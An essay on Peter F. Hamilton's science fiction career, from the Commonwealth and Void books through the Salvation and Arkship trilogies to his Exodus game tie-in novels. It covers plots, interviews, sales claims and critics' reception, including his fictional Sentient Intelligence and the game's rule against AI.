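The Commonwealth develops a weapon that can make a star explode, and comes close to killing the whole species. In the end it destroys the device jamming the barrier, and the prison closes again. On Far Away, the Guardians steer the planet's weather into one storm and wreck the Starflyer's ship. Myo, a policewoman genetically designed to be incorruptible, nearly dies of a breakdown when she has to choose between arresting a man she has hunted for more than a century and saving the human race.

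Del Rey's interviewer asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 had influenced the book, in which most of humanity watches a terrorist attack on the news. Hamilton replied that the parallel had never occurred to him. He thought the scene was inevitable in a society where everybody has access to all the news.

### The Sentient Intelligence

The Sentient Intelligence, or SI, is the one neighbour the Commonwealth created. It is made up of conscious minds that developed from some of the very capable programs CST wrote to control its wormholes, which caused considerable public controversy. Sheldon and Isaacs gave the minds a planet, Vinmar, with enough computers to house them and enough generators to make them independent. According to the timeline on Fandom, the SI shrank its wormhole to a microscopic width in 2178, so that data could pass through but trains couldn't. Humans may not visit,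 according to the Kirkus review of *Judas Unchained*.

The SI is officially neutral, but it is curious and likes the information humans send it. It advises the Commonwealth's leaders to find out why the two stars vanished. The SI wants the *Second Chance* to fly, so when terrorists seize the ship's construction site, it breaks encryption that their technician had expected to last a century. It makes a bargain with Mellanie Rescorai, a young aspiring journalist, and her link to it later lets her organise the evacuation of Randtown after the Primes cut off everyone else. It also helps Sheldon collapse the enemy's wormholes.

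It won't do more than that. Its reason is that if it helped at every hint of trouble, humans would depend on it completely, it would become their master, and they would eventually rebel. All The Tropes calls the timing of its interventions odd and sometimes a little too convenient for the plot. That seems fair. Hamilton needed an ally strong enough to matter in a war but unwilling to win it. The argument about dependence explains its restraint and is a reasonable thing for such a mind to believe.

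In an undated interview, Del Rey asked Hamilton how close real science was to true artificial intelligence, and whether people should worry about what it might become. The interview dates from about March 2004, when *Pandora's Star* came out in America, because Hamilton was still working on its sequel, under the title "Judas Unleashed". He said that, depending on the expert, true AI was "either just round the corner, or completely impossible", and that either answer gave science fiction writers plenty to work with. He called the evolution of an AI into something new a "singularity event", a change nobody could predict or explain, so "we don't know if it would become hostile".

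Hamilton was admitting that he didn't know what would happen in the real world. The SI's behaviour was a separate choice, made for the novel. He said he had made this evolved AI indifferent to us, then added "Almost." That qualification is important, because the SI often intervenes in events. But he never offered the SI as a forecast, so it would be a mistake to take its mildness as reassurance from him.

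### The Void and ANA

Sources differ on the dates of the Void trilogy, partly because the first two volumes came out a year later in America than in Britain. The British first editions of *The Dreaming Void*, *The Temporal Void* and *The Evolutionary Void* came out in 2007, 2008 and 2010, according to the SF Encyclopedia. Sources also differ on how long after *Judas Unchained* the trilogy is set. The encyclopedia gives 1,500 years and Hamilton gave about 1,300, but the publishers' synopses place the story in the 3580s, a gap of 1,200 years.

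By then humanity has divided. Highers carry biononics, microscopic machinery that keeps their bodies young without rejuvenation, while Advancers rely on altered genes. Anyone tired of having a body can download into ANA (Advanced Neural Activity), a virtual existence in which death is very unlikely. ANA is nearly the reverse of the SI, since its inhabitants began as people and moved into the machine. A faction called the Accelerators wants to go further and evolve into something with no physical existence.

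The threat this time is the Void, a sealed miniature universe at the centre of the galaxy that is swallowing everything around it. Inigo, an astrophysicist, dreams of the life inside, and hundreds of millions of people share his dreams through the gaiafield, a network that connects most people's minds. A religion forms whose followers want to move into the Void. According to Penguin Random House's *Commonwealth* page, the Void runs on energy drawn from planets, stars and whole galaxies, so their pilgrimage could kill everyone else.

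Inigo dreams of Edeard, a young man with psychic powers in a world that looks medieval. Edeard discovers he can go back and change his past decisions, but each correction goes wrong in a new way. Fantasy Hotlist, a book blog, asked Hamilton in 2010 whether he had taken this from the film *Groundhog Day*. He had noticed the likeness only once he started writing those scenes, and he summed up Edeard's story as "No good deed goes unpunished." He wasn't convinced that the chapters were fantasy and preferred to call them "planetary romance", an older kind of adventure story set on an exotic world.

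Hamilton had intended the trilogy to stand alone, and kept asking his agent whether it had too many references to earlier events. He told Fantasy Hotlist he was "almost smug" that the ending was extremely close to the one he had plotted five years earlier. It was better received than the ending of *The Naked God*, which had caused arguments. A reader commenting under the interview thought it had a few convenient escapes but was probably his best ending to a major series.

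### Newcastle, the Realms and the Fallers

Hamilton then took a partial break from the Commonwealth. *Manhattan in Reverse* (2011) collects the short stories he had written since *A Second Chance at Eden*. He finds short stories "incredibly difficult", and he had so few that he had to write another, a Paula Myo case, to fill the book.

*Great North Road* (2012) is a standalone novel of more than a thousand pages in a new setting. In 2143 someone murders a member of the North family, a clan of wealthy clones, in Newcastle upon Tyne. The method matches killings of twenty years earlier, for which Angela Tramelo is still in prison. Half the book follows the detective, Sid Hurst, and half follows an expedition into the jungles of the planet St Libra to find out whether the killer is human. Hamilton's family came from Newcastle, and he spent several days walking the streets where Hurst's story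 is set. He told Savage, in *Interview with Peter F. Hamilton, author of Great North Road*, that he liked detective stories because an investigation shows the reader a whole society without an obvious lecture. He also didn't want to be known as the author of a specific series, as he had said when he stopped writing about Greg Mandel.

The following year he wrote three fantasy novels for readers of seven and up, about a girl called Taggie who discovers that she is heir to a magical realm. The first appeared in 2014 as *The Queen of Dreams*, under the name Peter Hamilton, and was republished in 2015 as *The Secret Throne*. The other two are *The Hunting of the Princes* and *A Voyage Through Air*.

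*The Abyss Beyond Dreams* (2014) and *Night Without Stars* (2016) finished the Commonwealth series. In 2010 Hamilton had expected to write a trilogy with nobody from the earlier books in it, but he wrote two volumes and brought back Nigel Sheldon as the hero of the first. It is set in 3326, about 250 years before the Void trilogy, though the SF Encyclopedia mistakenly places it a century after. The Raiel, an ancient species that guards the Void, persuade Sheldon to enter it. He finds a planet called Bienvenido, where the descendants of lost colonists are fighting the Fallers, a hive mind that can copy humans. In the second book, the Void has expelled Bienvenido and the Fallers to a place millions of light years from the Commonwealth.

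### Del Rey and the sales figures

*Pandora's Star* seems to have been Hamilton's first book with Del Rey. Penguin Random House dates its edition to 2 March 2004. The editor Betsy Mitchell may have brought him from Warner Aspect, his previous American publisher. Publishers Weekly's *Betsy Mitchell to Leave Del Rey* lists Hamilton among her authors and Warner Aspect among her previous employers, but it doesn't mention her role in his move.

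The move to Del Rey gave Hamilton a stable American publisher. Warner had split his books, but Del Rey published *Pandora's Star* as a single 768-page hardback, which Publishers Weekly called proof that "intelligent space opera" was no contradiction. In 2011 Del Rey also reissued the first two Mandel novels in one volume. Nothing suggests that the new publisher changed what he wrote.

He also became a regular guest at the big American conventions. In July 2012 he attended San Diego's Comic-Con for the first time and received its Inkpot Award for achievement, according to GamesRadar's *Peter F Hamilton Comic-Con interview*. Dragon Con in Atlanta made him its literary guest of honour in 2015 (Douglas, 2015, *2015 Artist and Literary Guests of Honor*). He was not nominated for a Hugo, the best-known science fiction award. He told Fantasy Hotlist that any award was welcome but that he didn't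 get "all torn up" about missing a nomination, since authors weren't in competition, or at least he wasn't.

It is safe to say that Hamilton has sold more than two million books over his career, but doubtful that he had done so by 2004, as is usually claimed. His tenth novel that year supposedly brought him to that total and made him Britain's biggest-selling science fiction author. Goodreads repeats this without a source. *Peter F. Hamilton's books in order*, a guide Barnett wrote for the website of his British publisher, Pan Macmillan, gives the same number, but it was written some twenty years later and doesn't date the figure. If the figure was true in 2004, the total must be a good deal higher now. *Pandora's Star*, the 2004 novel, is also his ninth full-length novel, and is the tenth only if a novella or a short children's book is counted.

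### Doorstoppers and billionaires

Length remained the most common complaint. The South China Morning Post's review of *Pandora's Star* counted 1,144 pages and 43 main characters in the paperback. Kirkus Reviews found *Judas Unchained* often compelling, just as often ponderous, and "too long by half". Even Kara.Reviews, which loved *Pandora's Star*, found that nearly a hundred pages passed before any character reappeared, and that the book covered too many technologies to explore one in depth. Hamilton told Fantasy Hotlist that "every story is its own length", and that he enjoyed the complexity but wouldn't pad a short plot if he thought of one. This explains why the books are long but doesn't quite answer Kirkus's point that *Judas Unchained* needed fewer pages.

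He had used almost the same words in 2007, when SFFWorld asked him about a harsher criticism. The novelist M. John Harrison had called worldbuilding "the great clomping foot of nerdism", an attempt to survey exhaustively a place that isn't there. Hamilton said his novels needed some worldbuilding to hold together, and that there were no rules about how to write.

Opinions of his characters vary. Mellanie first appears as a shallow teenager with a rich older lover. Kara.Reviews initially wrote her off, but came to admire how Hamilton makes her brave in a crisis while still having her look for an advantage. Hamilton told Sci-Fi Bulletin that he picks his main characters for their outlook on events and tries to give each a valid reason for acting, whether or not he agrees with it. With 43 of them, some were likely to have little personality beyond that outlook.

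Very rich men with a philanthropic streak run many of Hamilton's fictional societies, and Cooper asked how far we should rely on their real counterparts, the owners of rocket companies. Hamilton blamed politics, saying that governments had funded the Moon landings because of the Cold War but had since lost interest, and private money had filled the gap. He regarded this as an intermediate stage, because falling launch costs would soon let in small research institutions and "mere millionaires".

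That addresses space exploration but not the novels. The objection to them is the one critics made to Julia Evans and her grateful workman, that everybody's welfare depends on the owner being decent. Hamilton does see the danger in great wealth. He told Del Rey in 2004 that the rich would probably be the first to modify their children, and that humanity might split into subspecies as a result. In *Great North Road*, only the very rich can buy the gene therapy that makes Tramelo age one year in every ten, which Hamilton described to Savage as "another way they grow apart from the rest of us". In the Commonwealth, though, anti-ageing treatment is available to nearly everyone, and the man who owns the railway is on the right side and is the one the Raiel ask to go into the Void.

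## Salvation, audiobooks and the Exodus game, 2018 to 2026

After seven Commonwealth books, Hamilton invented another society, and again he began with how people travel. The Salvation Sequence consists of *Salvation* (2018), *Salvation Lost* (2019) and *The Saints of Salvation* (2020). In it, about two hundred years from now, a company called Connexion runs a network of portals that people walk through to get to work, other continents and other stars.

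### Paired portals

The two halves of a portal start out in the same place, and somebody has to carry one to its destination. Ships can travel at close to the speed of light at most, so opening a route to another star takes years. After that, anybody can step across instantly. Hamilton explained the system in an undated book talk with John Knych, apparently recorded shortly before *The Helium Sea* came out in June 2026. He acknowledged that the American writer Larry Niven had used something similar long before.

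Hamilton had worked out how the world would change if moving things cost almost nothing. If the Sahara needs fresh water, a portal can deliver ice from the Antarctic. Factories can move to inhospitable places where their pollution won't matter, and two hundred years of toxic waste can leave Earth for good. One character lives in Scotland and walks to work in London. Hamilton compared the portal network to the London Underground map, which shows the order of the stations but not their real positions. He also wrote a passage about portals that stand in a circle but connect back to back, so that a traveller looking through them sees a straight line ending at the back of his own head. His editor cut it, thinking it would only confuse people.

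Hamilton thought cheap travel would have a drawback. It would break down barriers between societies, and he expected that to push them towards a single culture, which he would regret.

The portals serve much the same purpose as the Commonwealth's trains, including moving heavy industry away from where people live. The bigger change in *Salvation* is how Hamilton tells the story.

### Travellers' tales

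In *Salvation*, five people set out to investigate an alien spacecraft, and each tells a story on the way. Hamilton had seen this structure in *Hyperion*, Dan Simmons's 1989 novel about a group of pilgrims, and he traced it back to Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. He had wanted to use it for years but knew that everyone would accuse him of copying Simmons. By the time he wrote *Salvation* he no longer cared, and people did say it.

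The attraction was practical, because a science fiction writer has to explain things like portals, and a character recounting her own past can do it without the "data-dumps" of Night's Dawn. Hamilton values detective stories for the same reason, and he told Knych's readers that the need to explain is also part of why his books are long. In a contemporary novel a man can get up, go to the airport and fly somewhere in three sentences, but if he commutes by portal the reader has to see how he does it. This is a better defence of long books than his remark in 2010 that every story is its own length, though it applies more to the opening of a trilogy than to the third volume.

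### Misplaced trust

When Knych asked where the trilogy came from, Hamilton said there was never one idea. The main one he could name was the trust people place in others and "how misplaced that is a lot of the time". He connected this misplaced trust with a "post-truth era" in which people don't know whom to turn to in a crisis.

In the Salvation Sequence, a spacecraft seems to have crashed on a remote planet, but the SF Encyclopedia likens it to a Trojan Horse. The aliens responsible, the Olyix, have chosen humanity as an offering to their God at the End of Time, and their harvest nearly wipes humans out.

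A second strand, set much further in the future, follows descendants of the people who escaped. They too have misplaced their trust. Their culture grew out of one whose members alternate between male and female, an idea Hamilton thought Iain Banks had handled very well in his Culture novels. It began as a liberal way to end inequality between the sexes, which Hamilton considers a good aim. Over the generations it became doctrine, and anyone who left it became a rebel. The descendants build weapons and fight the Olyix because doctrine requires it, and Hamilton said this was why they were doing so badly. His favourite character in the trilogy, a young woman called Yirella, helps resolve the crisis by defying convention.

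Hamilton was complaining about what happens to people who stop questioning an idea, and he started with an idea he liked. So it would be unfair to call this another attack on the left, though readers who remember the quarrel over the Mandel books might suspect one.

The stricter societies also changed the tone of his fiction. In *Interview with Peter F. Hamilton* (Middletown Public Library's Science Fiction Book Club, 2020), a club member remarked that his recent books were tamer than the hedonistic early ones. Hamilton said the change was not deliberate. He explained that his characters behave as their society lets them, and his recent societies gave most citizens fewer options.

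### A short film and an audiobook

The computer games and television series that Hamilton proposed in 1995 seem to have come to nothing. His agent has since sold the screen rights to the Commonwealth novels more than once, usually as an eighteen-month option, but he told the library's book club that each option expired before production began. Netflix did adapt one of his short stories, "Sonnie's Edge" from *A Second Chance at Eden*, for its animated anthology series *Love, Death & Robots* in 2019, according to the British Fantasy Society's *Meet Our Fantasycon 2026 Guests of Honour*. A short story suits an anthology of short films, while *Pandora's Star* would be expensive to film because it has six hundred planets.

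Hamilton wrote *Light Chaser*, which Tor.com published in 2021, with the British writer Gareth L. Powell. It is the only co-written book in the SF Encyclopedia's list of Hamilton's work.

In the same year, Hamilton began releasing the Arkship trilogy (*A Hole in the Sky*, *The Captain's Daughter* and *Queens of an Alien Sun*) as audiobooks. In an October 2021 interview for *Parallel Worlds* magazine, he told Cunliffe that he had started with audio only because the audiobook company Tantor made the first offer. The last recording came out in 2022, and Angry Robot began publishing the trilogy in print with *A Hole in the Sky* in 2026.

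The trilogy takes place on the *Daedalus*, a generation ship whose passengers live and die on board so that their descendants can arrive. Hamilton took the name from Project Daedalus, a 1970s British Interplanetary Society study of how to build an interstellar spacecraft. A mutiny centuries ago has left the ship short of technology, and its people value little except physical work. When Frazer, a brilliant boy, is injured, they decide to "cycle" (euthanise) him. His teenage sister Hazel narrates, and she uses her favourite book, *Pride and Prejudice*, to make sense of the people around her. Hamilton finds the novel "mildly subversive" in the way it questions a rigid society.

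Hamilton had never written a novel in the first person before. He thought it worked because the story has one problem and a limited number of people, while his other books have a galaxy full of inhabited worlds. A teenager also suited him because Hazel is still learning how the ship works, so the reader can learn with her. He hoped for readers of any age, and said the book was categorised as young adult because its heroine is young. He told Cunliffe that the story "speaks to the danger of blind faith to authority figures", which could also describe the far-future half of Salvation.

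### Building a universe for Exodus

*Exodus* is a science fiction role-playing game from Archetype Entertainment, a studio owned by Wizards of the Coast, Hasbro's games company. James Ohlen, who had worked on the fantasy game *Baldur's Gate*, joined to lead the studio in 2020 and wanted novelists to help invent the setting. He recalled in Hasbro's *Five minutes with … James Ohlen* (2025) that the team sorted its favourite science fiction authors into four tiers, with Hamilton in the first, and thought it would be lucky to get somebody from the third.

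He joined early and spent about two years writing descriptions of species, planets, weapons and ships, some based on the studio's outlines and some entirely his own. He told SFFWorld in 2025 that the game's story was the one thing he didn't contribute to directly, although he helped with several of its settings. He then spent another two years on *The Archimedes Engine* (2024), a 928-page novel that forms a single story with its sequel, *The Helium Sea* (2026).

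Hamilton most enjoyed the artwork. He would send the studio's artists a description, and they would return a painting with their own ideas added. In *'Exodus: The Helium Sea' Author Peter F. Hamilton Talks Universe Crafting*, he told Spry (2026) that his favourite place in the novels is Kingsnest, a glass bubble about the size of Jupiter and full of air. People cross it in wooden sailing ships, among clouds and small round lakes.

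The novels are tie-ins, books set in a world that belongs to a game, film or series. In the 1990s Hamilton had objected to "sharecropping" in other writers' settings, though he wrote *Lightstorm* (1998), a short children's book for a shared series called The Web. Exodus only partly fits that description, since he told Spry that it was "partially my universe to write in" and reported no restrictions except keeping the setting consistent. He doesn't control the setting, though, and he left the ending open so that he could return, he told SFFWorld, "if they ask me to".

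Hamilton told Cooper that his story takes place roughly 150 years after the game, in another solar system. Spry calls the books prequels, which is true only in the sense that they came out before the game.

### Time dilation and the Celestials

Nothing in Exodus travels faster than light, and people have no shortcuts like the Commonwealth's wormholes. In Archetype Entertainment's timeline, ark-ships leave a dying Earth around 2200. The first fleets reach the Centauri Cluster, a dense group of stars 16,000 light years away, around the year 18,000. The dates are rounded, but they mean the ships flew at very nearly the speed of light.

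At such speeds, time passes more slowly on board than for everyone else, an effect of Einstein's theory of relativity called time dilation. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, one year on the ship is about seven years outside, and the ratio rises steeply as the ship gets closer to light speed.

The setting depends on this difference. The first settlers sent out a signal calling the other ark-ships to the cluster, and those ships have been arriving ever since. Ohlen described passengers who, by their own reckoning, were on Earth only a century or two ago. Over thousands of years of war and genetic engineering, the settlers' descendants have become the Celestials, a range of species who now rule the cluster. Archetype Entertainment's *The Celestials* puts the gap at twenty-five thousand years of evolution and describes the Celestials as seeing newly arrived humans as barely more than animals.

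Hamilton's hero, Finn, is a human born under the Crown Dominion, an alliance of five great Celestial houses whose human subjects are little better than serfs. According to Penguin Random House's *Exodus*, an ark-ship everyone had thought lost arrives and gives him a chance to become a Traveler, one of the humans who fly between the stars on humanity's behalf. In *The Helium Sea*, an exiled faction returns for revenge after seven thousand years. Finn and his allies try to use the crisis to win humans some independence, and search for ancient artefacts that might help. The first book is named after one of the cluster's old technologies. Archetype Entertainment's *Archimedes Engine* dates its invention to the aftermath of the Formation Wars, in which rival dominions destroyed some of the habitable planets they were fighting over.

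The first novel covers forty years and the second ten. Characters leave on separate missions at different speeds, so their ages and calendars diverge, and Hamilton told Spry that bringing them all to one place at one time took "a lot of plotting". Some characters in Salvation trust the wrong people, and Hamilton said that much of the book misdirects the reader too, because some of the people who seem to be on the bad side are not.

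Time dilation affects the game differently, because players keep going home. The hero, Jun Aslan, hunts for relics of dead civilisations and brings them back to the city of Persepolis. Ten or forty years may pass there during a journey, and friends who stayed behind have aged and lived with the player's decisions. Drew Karpyshyn, the game's narrative director, told Miller (2026), in *The Universe of Exodus*, that the light-speed limit adds emotional weight to leaving home and shapes how societies in different systems develop. Every trip in Exodus means lost time with people at home, whereas in *Salvation* only the first trip to a star is slow, and after that a family can live on several planets and still have dinner together.

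Hamilton told Knych that no technology developed in his lifetime would take humans out of the solar system. He said even a voyage to Mars would expose them to radiation and damage their kidneys, and he saw only a scientific reason to go, whereas European explorers had an economic one.

### The rule against AI

Hamilton told SFFWorld about two prohibitions, "no FTL [faster-than-light] starships, no AI". He gave no reason for excluding AI, and Archetype doesn't seem to have published one.

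The rule probably excludes machines with purposes of their own, like the Commonwealth's Sentient Intelligence, since *The Helium Sea* still has capable computers. In a chapter that accompanies Spry's interview, a character called Neusch tries to rescue two sisters from a tower that armed intruders are attacking, using an artificial body he controls remotely. The body aims its own guns, and a program called the CI reports that the building has lost contact with the city and helps him look for a way out. None of this software appears to have purposes of its own.

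There is a good storytelling reason to leave out a superior AI. Hamilton had to explain repeatedly why the Sentient Intelligence didn't simply win the war. In Exodus the Celestials already provide minds far beyond the human, and because they descend from people they can have houses, heirs and grudges. A superior AI would fill the same role. This is only a guess at the designers' thinking, and such AIs may have existed earlier in the setting's history. Archetype Entertainment's *The Elohim* describes gates that interstellar trade depends on and that can close for centuries as a punishment. It raises the possibility that "the ghost of some ancient artificial intelligence" controls them.

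Hamilton doesn't seem to have made any clear statement about present-day AI in his interviews of 2025 and 2026.

### A game that keeps moving

Hamilton finished *The Helium Sea* before the game had a firm release date. He was going through the edits by June 2025, and Cooper had expected the book that December, but Random House Worlds published it in America on 16 June 2026.

The game has been delayed further. In March 2025 Hasbro was promising it for 2026. That December, Robertson (2025) gave early 2027 as the release date in *WATCH 'THE RISE OF JUN ASLAN' TRAILER*. It is now scheduled for 7 April 2027, according to Archetype Entertainment's *EXODUS LAUNCHES APRIL 7, 2027* (2026). Hamilton meant *The Archimedes Engine* as an introduction for players, and on this schedule the game will come out two and a half years after the book.

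### Fantasycon and *Heavy Light*

The British Fantasy Society chose Hamilton as a guest of honour for Fantasycon 2026, its convention in Glasgow that October. He had first attended Fantasycon in the early 1990s, when it was in Birmingham, but had never been one of its guests of honour. Asked before the event what he was proudest of, he said it was having lasted so long. He had been in print for more than thirty years and had seen good authors publish two or three nice books and fade away.

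On *The Write Place* in 2026, Hamilton described writing as still a slog. He told Knych that he would rewrite nearly all his old books if he had the time, and that *Mindstar Rising* would keep its story but become quite a different novel. He now spends longer on each day's revision and cuts whole paragraphs.

In September 2026 he was writing *Heavy Light*, which the British Fantasy Society describes as a standalone science fiction spy thriller. It is probably the book he had mentioned to Knych, a standalone set in a new universe. For his new work he had been reading about a theory that consciousness creates space and time, though he admitted he couldn't understand it.

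Hamilton may also return to an older setting. In 2021 he told Cunliffe that he planned to write the story of Sanctuary, part of the Salvation universe. In 2025 he told SFFWorld that one of two books his agent had proposed would probably revisit an earlier series, but he didn't name the series.

He doubts he will write another trilogy on the scale of Night's Dawn or the Void. He told Knych that such a project is a huge commitment and that he is conscious of running out of time. He expected the book after his current one to stand alone too, though he could imagine writing another pair. In 1996 he promised that his books would get thinner, but he later wrote the very long *Pandora's Star*. His age and his new habit of cutting make the latest forecast more believable.
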